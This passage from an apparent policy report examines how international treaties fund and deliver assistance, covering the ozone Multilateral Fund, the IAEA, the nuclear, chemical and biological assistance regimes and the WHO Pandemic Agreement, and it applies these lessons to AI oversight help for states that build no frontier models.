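By 2014 the Fund had provided more than $3 billion, according to UNEP. Donors had paid in more than $4 billion by the end of 2019. The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and nearly all developing countries stopped using CFCs around the 2010 deadline.

In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases replaced many of the older chemicals and do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that the Fund has approved initial plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total. This is an easier test than the CFC deadline, because most developing countries have so far only had to freeze their use of HFCs,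 at a level that includes an allowance for older chemicals.

Outside reviews have been favourable. The parties hired consultants to evaluate the Fund in 1995, 2004 and 2012. ICF International, the firm that carried out the 2012 evaluation, judged the Fund effective and efficient and found that its projects had generally delivered the promised cuts. In 2019 MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses the agencies they finance, also concluded that the Fund was well run but had paid little attention to gender.

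None of these reviewers could compare the results with an ozone treaty that had no fund. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a state that stayed out risked losing supplies and customers. Substitutes became cheaper as companies in rich countries adopted them. The Fund was probably decisive in persuading China and India to join, but it is much less clear how much of the later phase-out its grants caused.

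Payment for results also depends on accurate measurement. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, from atmospheric measurements, that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used in foam, had already been rising for several years, although governments declared almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, whose government had accepted money from the Fund to end CFC production. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement against illegal production, and emissions fell again.

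### The 2027–2029 replenishment

Every three years the protocol's expert panel on technology and economics estimates how much developing countries need, and the parties negotiate a total. For 2027–2029 the panel estimated $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency recommended a sum comparable to the record $965 million for 2024–2026.

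A duty to meet all agreed costs did not stop donors from negotiating the total down. At their meeting in Kigali on 7 November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat divides into $360 million of new contributions and $335 million carried over. This is 28 per cent less than the previous total and covers between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimated need.

The shortfall may be less serious than it looks. The Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the Fund carried over a large amount of unspent money. Slow projects may have limited some countries more than lack of money did. But delay moves part of the cost into the next period, for which the panel already estimates a need of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, according to allAfrica.

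### The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund

The IAEA pays for most of its technical help from a fund of voluntary contributions. Member governments negotiate a yearly target, and the agency suggests each member's share based on the UN scale. In the early 2020s the target was roughly €90 million a year, and members usually paid more than 90% of it. The agency's regular budget, which members must pay and which covers inspections, was more than four times as large.

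Recipients complain that the money is unpredictable, even though the payment rate is above 90 per cent, far better than most voluntary funds achieve. The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, has long asked for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". A shortfall of 5 per cent is about €4.5 million, and no recipient can know beforehand whose project will lose it. Some governments also pay late in the year, after the agency should have ordered equipment and booked experts.

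The target is also a poor measure of need. Donors and recipients bargain over it alongside the regular budget, so members can pay 95 per cent of a low target and still leave many sound projects unfunded.

When the IAEA allocates money, it considers whether a state has paid its suggested share, and it may delay the projects of a poor state that has not. The pressure to pay therefore falls mainly on recipients, since rich states usually have no projects the agency could delay.

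Donors have some reasons to prefer this arrangement. They see much of the programme as development aid, which their parliaments normally vote on each year, and they can give more to projects they particularly value. The IAEA's high payment rate suggests that a target with a named share for each state puts pressure on states to pay, even when they have no legal debt. A drafter who could not obtain assessed funding might reasonably copy this arrangement.

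### What states would owe a safety agency

Suppose a new treaty on AI or another existential risk creates an agency with a budget of $100 million a year and the same members as the UN. The UN scale for 2025–2027 starts from each country's share of world income and reduces the rate for countries with low income per person or heavy debt. No state pays more than 22 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01 per cent.

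The table applies these rates to the agency, then shows the effect of a lower ceiling or a higher floor. In the ceiling column, no state pays more than 15 per cent, and the other states share the shortfall. The floor column assumes that 50 states pay 0.1 per cent instead of the minimum rate, and that the others share the saving.

| State | UN rate | Bill on $100 million | With a 15 per cent ceiling | With a 0.1 per cent floor |
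|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $22.0 million | $15.0 million | $20.9 million |
| China | 20.004% | $20.0 million | $15.0 million | $19.0 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $6.9 million | $8.4 million | $6.6 million |
| Least developed country at the minimum rate | 0.001% | $1,000 | $1,207 | $100,000 |

The ceiling shifts $12 million in charges from the two largest payers to the other members, raising their bills by about 21 per cent. The higher floor multiplies the poorest states' bills by 100 but brings in less than $5 million. A floor may have some symbolic value in showing that every member contributes, but it is an inefficient way to raise money, and $100,000 could pay for several local inspectors.

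Article III of MIRI's September draft lets the Executive Council set the minimum and maximum contributions. The permanent members of the Security Council all sit on the Executive Council, so large payers would have a direct say over their own limits.

The Montreal Protocol divides payers from recipients differently. China counts as a developing country under it and has received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other state. When the Fund began, this was uncontroversial, and as late as 2000 China paid only about 1 per cent of the UN budget. An AI treaty that copied the ozone list would excuse the state with the second-largest UN bill and one of the two leading AI industries. If China alone became exempt, the American bill would rise to $27.5 million without a ceiling:

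22 ÷ (100 − 20.004) × 100 = $27.5 million

American legislators would probably not accept this. A new fund would need a rule for reclassifying states as they grow richer, preferably one that applies automatically, because a state that receives money has little reason to vote to end its own eligibility.

### When the largest donor stops paying

Suppose the agency spends $70 million on inspections and administration and $30 million on helping poorer states. If the $30 million is voluntary and the largest donor gives 40 per cent of it, that donor's departure removes $12 million and leaves $18 million. If $8 million must still go on permanent staff and buildings, the money for courses and equipment falls from $22 million to $10 million, a loss of 55 per cent. Inspections continue as before, so poorer states have the same duties but about half the practical help.

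The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, has the same weakness. Since 2022 it has missed its target of at least $300 million a year, and governments pledged $134.93 million at the 2025 climate conference, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. A year later they pledged about $50.2 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. Spain provided $27.8 million, more than half of the total, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

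Assessed contributions give assistance only limited protection. If the whole $100 million is assessed and the United States withholds its $22 million, spreading the cut evenly across the budget reduces assistance from $30 million to $23.4 million. But the other members might protect inspections and take the entire loss from assistance, which would leave only $8 million. A treaty could prevent this by fixing a minimum share of the budget for assistance.

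States do not always pay what they legally owe. By early 2026 the United States owed more than $2 billion to the UN's regular budget. A state whose arrears reach two years of dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but it can avoid that by paying just enough to stay below the limit. Unpaid dues remain a debt that a later government may settle, whereas a state owes nothing if it never pledged a voluntary contribution.

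The Multilateral Fund also limits the damage by forbidding commitments before contributions arrive, a rule in its terms of reference in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*. If a donor withdraws, the Fund approves fewer new projects but should not have to abandon a factory halfway through its conversion. However, money may sit unspent while applicants wait. A safety agency could adopt the same rule for buildings and equipment, and keep a year's reserve for salaries so that a single missed payment wouldn't break up a trained team.

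### Whether the ozone model would transfer

The Multilateral Fund dealt with an unusually well-defined problem. Few companies produced CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes for most uses existed or were nearly ready, so accountants could compare the cost of a machine that used CFCs with the cost of one that didn't. Donors and recipients could count CFCs in kilograms, and scientists could check the total by measuring the amount in the air.

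Most existential risks lack these features. Thousands of laboratories can work with dangerous microbes, and a researcher can copy an AI method at almost no cost. A banned AI system has no safe substitute that does the same things, so a government cannot easily calculate what compliance costs it. If it claims the profit its companies might have made from advanced AI, the figure could be almost anything. Nobody can measure safety as directly as scientists measure CFC-11 in air samples.

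Even the parties to the ozone treaty struggle when measurements disagree. Emissions of HFC-23, an extremely potent greenhouse gas, appear higher in atmospheric data than in national reports. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties, meeting in Kigali, encouraged voluntary data sharing and asked for more research but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Payments tied to AI safety would face the same difficulty from the start, with much weaker data.

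Supporters of a similar fund can reply that drafters could design some of these features into a treaty. Drafters could regulate the step in the supply chain with the fewest producers, which for AI is probably the supply of advanced chips. They could also avoid the question of lost profits by listing eligible costs, such as a chip register, power meters, laboratory alarms or inspectors' salaries. These costs are easy to budget, and the fund could pay each instalment after auditors had found the register complete or the inspectors had passed a practical test. The Multilateral Fund set some precedent for paying a state to close an industry when it agreed in 1999 to give China $150 million to shut down its CFC production over about ten years.

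This reply is convincing for national oversight, where the fund would pay for identifiable things, but weaker for the risk itself. A state could keep a perfect chip register while a small group trained a dangerous model on unregistered hardware, and the fund would still pay in full. Closure payments could also encourage governments to build data centres in the hope of being paid to close them, so a fund would need a cut-off date set before negotiations became serious.

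However a treaty is drafted, inspectors need salaries for as long as the hazard exists, whereas a converted refrigerator factory needs no further grants. The ozone panel expects funding needs to fall to between $600 million and $700 million by 2033–2035, according to allAfrica. A dedicated fund could reasonably pay to set up an inspectorate, but the annual cost would be safer in an assessed budget. The poorest states would need that support permanently, while others could take over the cost as their incomes rose. Donors may resist such an open-ended commitment, and UN discussions of funding for AI capacity building have so far concentrated on voluntary contributions.

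## Help once a disaster has begun

When a disaster begins, governments may have only hours to find help, so a treaty has to settle beforehand who decides that an emergency exists, who may ask for help and whether other states have to respond. It also has to settle who commands foreign teams, who pays for them and who compensates anyone they harm by mistake. A channel for reporting incidents, like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026, would pass on a warning but leave all of these questions open.

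### The nuclear Assistance Convention

States settled most of these questions for nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl. On 26 September 1986 they adopted the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, alongside the convention on early notification. The assistance convention entered into force in February 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties, including four international organisations.

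Under the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Centre for International Law's text, a State Party that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation, even if the accident began in another country and nobody has declared an emergency. A state downwind of a damaged reactor can request doctors and radiation surveys for its own territory, even if the government that owns the reactor does not ask for help.

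A state that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help, then tell the requesting state its answer and any terms. It may refuse even if it has radiation teams available. The duty to reply is still useful because a quick refusal lets the requesting state turn elsewhere. But the convention sets no deadline, so it is hard to argue that a slow answer is a breach.

The IAEA's own duty is firmer. It must provide the resources it has set aside for emergencies, pass the request to states that may have the right equipment, and coordinate the help if the requesting state asks.

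Suppose scrap dealers break open an old radiotherapy machine and contaminate part of a poor country's capital, and a foreign team comes to help. The country's government directs the overall operation, while the team's leader directly supervises its staff and equipment in cooperation with local officials. The government would choose which streets to survey first, but the team leader could presumably refuse to send people into a building that was too radioactive. Dividing command can cause friction, but few states would admit a foreign team they did not direct, or send experts without being able to protect them.

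The assisting state can offer its help free or ask for reimbursement. It must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities when it decides, but it may still charge them. If it charged $1,500 a day for each of 20 specialists, a month's work would cost $900,000, and the receiving state's finance ministry might hesitate while the contamination spread. A new treaty could prevent this delay by having a common fund pay for the first few weeks.

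The requesting state also bears most of the liability. It may not sue the helpers for damage they cause on its territory, and it must handle claims that others bring against them. If the foreign team accidentally contaminated a farm, the farmer would have to seek compensation from his own government. That government must also compensate the helpers for deaths, injuries and lost equipment. The main exception is wilful misconduct.

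These terms are hard on a state already in trouble, but without them many governments would keep their experts at home. Not every party has accepted them. A state may declare when it joins that the main rules on immunity and liability do not bind it, or that it will not protect helpers who are grossly negligent. Lawyers for an assisting government therefore have to check the other state's declarations before the team leaves, which takes up time on the first day of an emergency.

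### The IAEA's response network

The convention requires parties to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend, within the limits of their capabilities, and on what financial terms. The agency registers these offers through its Response and Assistance Network (RANET), which member states decided to create in 2000. RANET gained its 30th member in 2016 (IAEA, 2016) and had 43 by March 2024 (Gulf Today, 2024), about one for every three parties to the convention. The other parties are not necessarily in breach, since some have little to lend, but the IAEA has fewer countries to ask for help than the number of parties suggests.

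A state that registers assistance can still decline to provide it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has registered radiation surveys, laboratory analysis, medical support and advice on nuclear installations. Any IAEA member can request this help, but the Emirati authorities must approve it first, according to Gulf Today.

When a state requests help, the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre assesses the situation and gives initial advice, according to the agency's *International assistance*. The IAEA may then send a small fact-finding mission to advise the government on the spot and recommend whether larger teams should follow. This helps a state that does not know what to ask for, much as the Multilateral Fund's preparatory studies do for ozone projects.

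Most known cases have been small. In October 2010 a Mexican team from the network inspected a radioactive caesium source for cancer treatment that had been recovered in San Pedro Sula, Honduras. Ukraine has received equipment and other help through the network during the war, according to IAEA (2023). An earlier case shows why the convention also covers treatment abroad. In December 2001 three men in a Georgian forest warmed themselves beside two hot metal objects, which turned out to be strontium sources from abandoned Soviet generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for help, and hospitals in France and Russia treated two of the men.

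These cases suggest that the arrangement works when one state has a problem and others have specialists to spare. They are much weaker evidence of how it would work in a disaster that threatens many countries at once. After the Fukushima accident, Japan received much of its foreign help directly from the United States and other governments. In a worldwide emergency, each government would have a strong reason to keep its teams at home, and a duty merely to answer requests would not prevent it from doing so.

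### Chemical and biological attacks

Under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member undertakes to provide assistance through the OPCW and must choose at least one of three ways to do so. It can pay into a voluntary fund, sign an agreement to supply help on demand, or declare what it might provide if the OPCW appeals for help. A state has to make this choice in peacetime, when it is easier to be generous and other members can see who has not chosen.

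However, a small payment to the fund would satisfy the article, and the convention sets no penalty for a member that never chooses how to help. Fifteen years after the convention entered into force, fewer than half of the members had chosen.

A member can request help if it considers that someone has used chemical weapons against it, or that another state's banned activities threaten it. It does not need anyone's agreement that an attack has taken place. The Director-General must forward the request within 12 hours to the states that have volunteered emergency help, and must open an investigation within 24 hours. The investigators normally have 72 hours to report. The Executive Council then meets within 24 hours and has another 24 to decide, by simple majority, whether the OPCW should provide more help:

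24 + 72 + 24 + 24 = 144 hours, or six days

The Director-General can start emergency help at once, before the vote, if there is sufficient proof of victims and delay would be dangerous. This help draws on whatever resources the members have given the organisation for the purpose. The victim therefore gets quick aid on its own word, while the larger commitment waits until investigators have checked the claim. A new treaty could sensibly copy this order.

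Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention commits members to provide or support assistance to a state that asks for it, but only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has exposed that state to danger. No state is known to have invoked the article.

The condition causes two problems. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the decision, including one that had carried out the attack or was protecting the attacker. It can also take years to establish that an outbreak was not natural. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

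The members have partly worked around the article by agreeing at review conferences that states could provide emergency help while the Council considers the matter. That help is voluntary, so a victim would rely mostly on goodwill, its allies and the WHO.

| | Nuclear convention | Chemical convention, Article X | Biological convention, Article VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides there is an emergency | The state that needs help | The state that needs help, with an investigation afterwards | The Security Council |
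| What other states owe | A prompt answer | A contribution chosen in advance | Assistance or support, after the Council's decision |
| Who commands foreign teams | The host overall, with a team leader for staff and equipment | Left to separate agreements | Not covered |
| Who bears cost and liability | Mostly the host, unless the helper waives its costs | Left to separate agreements, with a voluntary fund for some costs | Not covered |

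### Medicines in return for early data

In a pandemic, most states need a share of scarce vaccines, tests and treatments more than they need foreign teams. In return, the country where an outbreak starts can offer pathogen samples or genetic sequences, which companies need to design these products. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 20 May 2025 is meant to establish this exchange.

The World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) defines a pandemic emergency as an international outbreak that is spreading widely among states or is likely to, threatens to exceed the capacity of their health systems, threatens substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid, coordinated international action. Under an older treaty, the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General takes expert advice and then decides whether an outbreak qualifies. States do not vote, so no state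 can block the decision with the kind of veto that weakens Article VII.

The bargain is in Article 12, which creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Governments are still negotiating the annex that will set out the details, but *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes features common to the main proposals. A national laboratory that finds a new virus would give the sample a permanent identifier, which would stay attached to any genetic sequence made from it. The laboratory could send the sample to a specialised laboratory in a network coordinated by the WHO, under an agreement that limits how others may use it and pass it on. The sequence would go into a recognised database.

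Each participating manufacturer signs a contract with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, it gives the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as they leave the factory. It donates at least 10 per cent of its output and reserves the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to public health risk and need, MyJoyOnline reports.

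The wording is softer than the figures suggest. Connected to India's *WHO member states adopt historic Pandemic Agreement to strengthen global health security* quotes the WHO's description, in which manufacturers provide access "targeting 20%" of production. A company that aimed for 20 per cent and delivered 14 might argue that it had complied, unless its contract was stricter. The price is also uncertain. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, describes the second 10 per cent as available "at cost", but an "affordable" price could include a profit. Governments also have to define "participating manufacturer" and decide what companies must provide in an outbreak that falls short of a pandemic.

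### What COVID-19 taught poorer states

Britain began mass vaccination against COVID-19 on 8 December 2020. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery to an African country, Ghana, eleven weeks later. It aimed to deliver about two billion doses worldwide in 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Africa had about 17 per cent of the world's people but received under 3 per cent of its vaccines, according to Capital FM's *African Groups Warn Open Pathogen Access Route Could Undercut Benefit-Sharing* (2026). That figure describes 2021 more accurately than the whole pandemic, because deliveries rose later, but the early doses mattered most.

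African scientists supplied data that countries around the world used. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that remembers this could reasonably conclude that early reporting brings immediate economic losses and only a vague prospect of help.

Olena Zarytska of Médecins Sans Frontières told AFP that companies had developed Ebola treatments from African patients' samples without any obligation to share them. She said African countries had limited supplies while the United States held stockpiles (CNA, *Final talks begin on missing piece for pandemic treaty*, 2026).

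The new percentages would not fix this by themselves. Suppose that every manufacturer took part and the WHO divided its 20 per cent strictly by population. Africa's share of world production would be:

0.17 × 20 = 3.4 per cent

This is barely more than Africa received from all sources in the worst period of COVID-19. Distributing doses by need could raise it considerably, and African governments could buy more themselves. Getting doses earlier would probably help more, since the WHO would receive its share during production rather than after rich countries had finished buying.

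COVID-19 also showed that governments can block exports of vaccines that manufacturers have agreed to supply. COVAX had arranged to buy hundreds of millions of doses from the Serum Institute of India, but India restricted exports in spring 2021 during a severe wave of infections at home. A contract between the WHO and a manufacturer would not prevent this, because it binds only the company. Poorer states therefore need binding terms from governments as well as from industry.

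### The dispute over the annex

The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, so no state had ratified it by late 2026. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and the assembly gave them another year. Their ninth formal round ended on 13 November without a deal, though both co-chairs reported progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report, lists three more rounds between January and March 2027.

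The African states want a "federated" system, in which the country or region that supplied samples and raw data would keep control of them. Before seeing the data, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with that country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. More than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. CNA reports that the emerging economies among them, such as South Africa, want companies to transfer technology, while the poorest countries mainly want the products.

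The European Union proposes a "hybrid" system that would keep existing databases and offer several kinds of access. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the developing countries' plan as a "transactional approach". *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes standard contracts, but Buder describes binding contracts as part of both models. The dispute seems to be more about who must sign contracts, how early and on what terms than about whether to have them. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that full obligations from the first stage of research would slow scientists down, burden small companies and push users to find the data elsewhere.

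That last argument is the strongest against the federated model. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the coronavirus sequence online, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a physical sample. If one laboratory publishes a sequence freely, a company need not sign anything to get it from another. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region in November 2026, replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Cullinan (2026) reports the exchange in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The reply has some force, since companies also need later samples to test their products, but it does not remove the problem.

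If researchers and companies could also get sequences without conditions, nobody would have a reason to choose the route with obligations. Negotiators could instead let researchers see sequences at once and require companies to contribute when they sell a product based on them. The identifiers would help to show which companies owed a contribution, although a manufacturer could still dispute that its product was based on a sequence.

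Drug companies are concerned about money. The WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, told AFP that some countries doubt whether companies would be able and motivated to take part "without a guarantee of return on investment". The industry's main international association has also resisted conditions on access to pathogens. Companies may still prefer a predictable obligation to a political demand for free doses in the middle of a pandemic. Since 2011, manufacturers have signed contracts with the WHO to share pandemic influenza vaccine, after Indonesia withheld bird flu samples in protest at the price of vaccines made from them. Companies will therefore agree to such terms, but whether they would deliver the vaccine in an influenza pandemic is still untested.

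The United States is largely outside the bargain. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, reports that the US withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026 and that Washington rejected the 2024 changes to the health regulations. American companies might still sign contracts with the WHO if they needed its samples. Without those companies, the 20 per cent would apply to a much smaller total, since American firms made or developed many of the most effective COVID-19 vaccines.

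### When a state will not ask

All these arrangements depend on the affected government wanting help. Under the Pandemic Agreement, too, foreign health teams deploy only at a state's request. Some governments refuse help because they fear espionage, embarrassment or a loss of control.

After the submarine *Kursk* sank on 12 August 2000, the Russian government waited four days before accepting British and Norwegian offers of help, and Norwegian divers opened the hatch on 21 August. All 118 men aboard died. Those who survived the initial explosions probably lived only a few hours, so the delay may not have caused any deaths, but nobody knew that at the time. In May 2008, Myanmar's military government kept out most foreign relief workers for about three weeks after Cyclone Nargis, which left some 138,000 people dead or missing.

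In 2016 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, addressed disaster relief in a set of draft articles. Under these, a state has a duty to seek help if a disaster "manifestly exceeds" its own capacity. It keeps the right to direct the response, and helpers need its consent, which it may not withhold arbitrarily. Several governments objected that international law contained no duty to seek help, only a power to do so. The articles are not yet binding, but in December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to turn them into a treaty by the end of 2027.

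Kohler's proposal for existential risks goes further, because other states could compel a government that refused to act. The usual argument from sovereignty is weaker for such risks than for a cyclone. A government that rejects food aid mainly harms its own people, but one that rejects help with an escaped pathogen endangers everyone. Delay is also more costly when the hazard spreads. If infections double every four days, a government that waits two weeks before asking will face about eleven times as many:

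2^(14 ÷ 4) = 11.3

Sovereignty still raises the practical question of who decides that a state cannot cope. If the government decides, it can always claim to have the problem under control. If its neighbours decide, they could use an accident as a pretext to enter a military laboratory or a data centre. A government that expected this might hide the accident for longer, in which case the treaty would make everyone less safe. Compulsion would also fall mainly on weak states, since nobody is likely to force a team of inspectors on a nuclear power.

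Myanmar's case suggests that who delivers aid matters more than the threat to impose it. France's foreign minister proposed using the UN doctrine of the "responsibility to protect" to deliver aid without consent, but the Security Council did not take up the proposal. After the UN Secretary-General visited, the generals admitted more relief workers through an arrangement led by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, their own regional body.

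A narrower duty would probably win more support. It could require a state to consult a technical agency once it had detected a specified, measurable event, such as sustained human transmission of an unknown pathogen. It could also require the state to answer offers of help within a day and give reasons for any refusal. The state could choose its helpers from a list agreed in advance. The nuclear Assistance Convention already requires both sides to protect confidential information, and helpers must try to coordinate with the host before publicising their work. Similar rules would make it less embarrassing for a state to ask for help.

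If the treaty requires a state to ask for help, it should also require other members to provide some, perhaps in forms they choose in advance, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government might still refuse to let outsiders into a secret site. In that case the treaty could at least require it to share measurements and samples, so that other states could start protecting themselves.

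## Help with AI oversight for states that build no frontier models

Most governments have to oversee AI built in other countries. In January 2025, frontier developers were mainly in the United States and China, and companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). Elsewhere, hospitals, banks and ministries use foreign systems, and the government usually has few people who can question developers' claims about these systems.

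A state that builds no frontier models may add little to the danger, but foreign AI can still harm it, as the breach of Australia's health portal showed. If it notices an incident early, it can also warn other states.

### What an overseeing government needs

| Need | Help with overseeing AI | Help with using or building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Courses on reading and repeating a safety test | Courses on writing applications or training models |
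| Models | Access for testing, sometimes before release or without safeguards | Cheap subscriptions or an openly released model |
| Computing power | Server time for tests | Server time for training local models |
| Incident reporting | An office that can receive reports, trace causes and warn other states | Customer support from the seller |
| A voice in setting rules | Travel money and technical advice for negotiators | A place in a development programme |

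Training in AI development overlaps with help with oversight, since someone who has trained a model will understand a safety test better. But a programme can train many programmers without giving the government any officials whose job is to question suppliers.

Suppose a health ministry is considering a foreign chatbot for its nurses, and the developer reports that the model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests. An official who can interpret a safety test will ask how many requests the testers made, and in which language. If they made only 50, the model failed once, and by the usual statistical standard its true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent. If all 50 were in English, the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond in the nurses' language, as the AI institutes' joint tests showed.

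The ministry could run a larger test cheaply, though for this kind of test it needs staff far more than computing power. Suppose it uses 6,000 prompts, and each prompt and its answer together take up 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, running the prompts would cost $60. If a local speaker needs three minutes to mark each answer, the marking would take 300 hours, or about two months of one person's time.

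Tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, are harder because they often require a version of the model without its safeguards, which a developer has little reason to give a small government. That government would do better to rely on a larger institute's results, if the institute is free to share them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) argues that sharing would benefit the British and American institutes themselves. Both are short of capacity, and if they share methods, software and early findings, their partners can contribute new research instead of repeating work the two have already done.

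Countries may not need a new institution for reporting AI incidents. Many already have a computer emergency team that handles cyberattacks. These teams could also take reports of AI incidents if each had a contact at every major developer and a rule for when to warn other countries.

Most proposals and programmes, however, help states to use or build AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems for people the market serves badly. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) describes a white paper from the Emirates Foundation that sets out steps from gaining access to AI to governing it. The foundation wants philanthropists to pay for independent evaluation, among other things. It also points out that institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years.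 An oversight office that depended on such grants would need at least four in a row to cover that decade.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

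The most strongly worded duty in Article 25, the convention's main article on cooperation, is also the vaguest. Parties "shall co-operate" to achieve the convention's purpose. They must also exchange relevant information about AI's effects on rights and democracy, including risks that appear in research, but only "as appropriate". The article only encourages them to work together to prevent and reduce those risks. It mentions assistance once, where it encourages parties to help states that have not yet joined, so a poor state could have a slightly better claim to help before joining than afterwards.

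The domestic duties are firmer. Each party must have an independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to do its work. Each party must also report on its progress within two years of joining and promote expert skills among the people who assess AI risks. A government with no AI specialists would have all of these duties but no right to a trainer or funding.

Two exceptions limit what the convention could do about extreme risks. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly leaves out research on systems that nobody can use yet. A party can either apply the convention's rules to private companies or take other suitable measures, and the EU has declared that it will use its 2024 AI Act.

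The convention was still not in force in late 2026. By 23 October, it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It can take effect only after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it and at least three more months have passed (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention needs four more ratifications, three of them from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

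Any state may join the treaty, but no African state has signed, and Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America. The latest signatory was Albania, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). Governments outside the treaty can already use the Council's published method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights. The method is useful for oversight, but it was not designed to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

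### The United Nations

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, China's proposal on cooperation in building AI capacity. The Assembly asked states to help developing countries, but resolutions of this kind are not binding. In August 2025 it adopted a second resolution, which set the terms for a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's 40 independent experts published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report is the UN's most useful result so far, and a ministry with no researchers can use it in the same way as the International AI Safety Report. The panel does not test models for governments or train their staff.

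Every UN member can speak at the Dialogue, which was not true of the ten-member network of AI institutes or the Council of Europe's negotiations. Eleven countries from outside the Council took part in those negotiations, none of them African. According to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, the Dialogue is meant to influence future rules, not to produce a binding treaty, so a government may be heard without having any part in a decision. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027. The same article reports that a UN-promoted network for AI capacity building was launched in Geneva, but mentions no budget or courses.

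Money has been slower to arrive. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is more than four times what the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has for 2027–2029, but contributions would be voluntary and no pledges are known. *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) lists skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" as uses for the money. A government could presumably ask for help with oversight under "skills", but that request would compete with much more popular uses.

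Oversight would take only a small part of such a fund. Suppose a national office employs ten people at $60,000 a year each and spends another $400,000 a year on premises, travel and tests. It would cost $1 million a year, and offices in 100 countries would cost $100 million a year. The full $3 billion would pay for them for 30 years. Drafters could therefore reserve 10 per cent for oversight, enough for three years, without greatly reducing the help for other purposes.

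### Chinese and Indian initiatives

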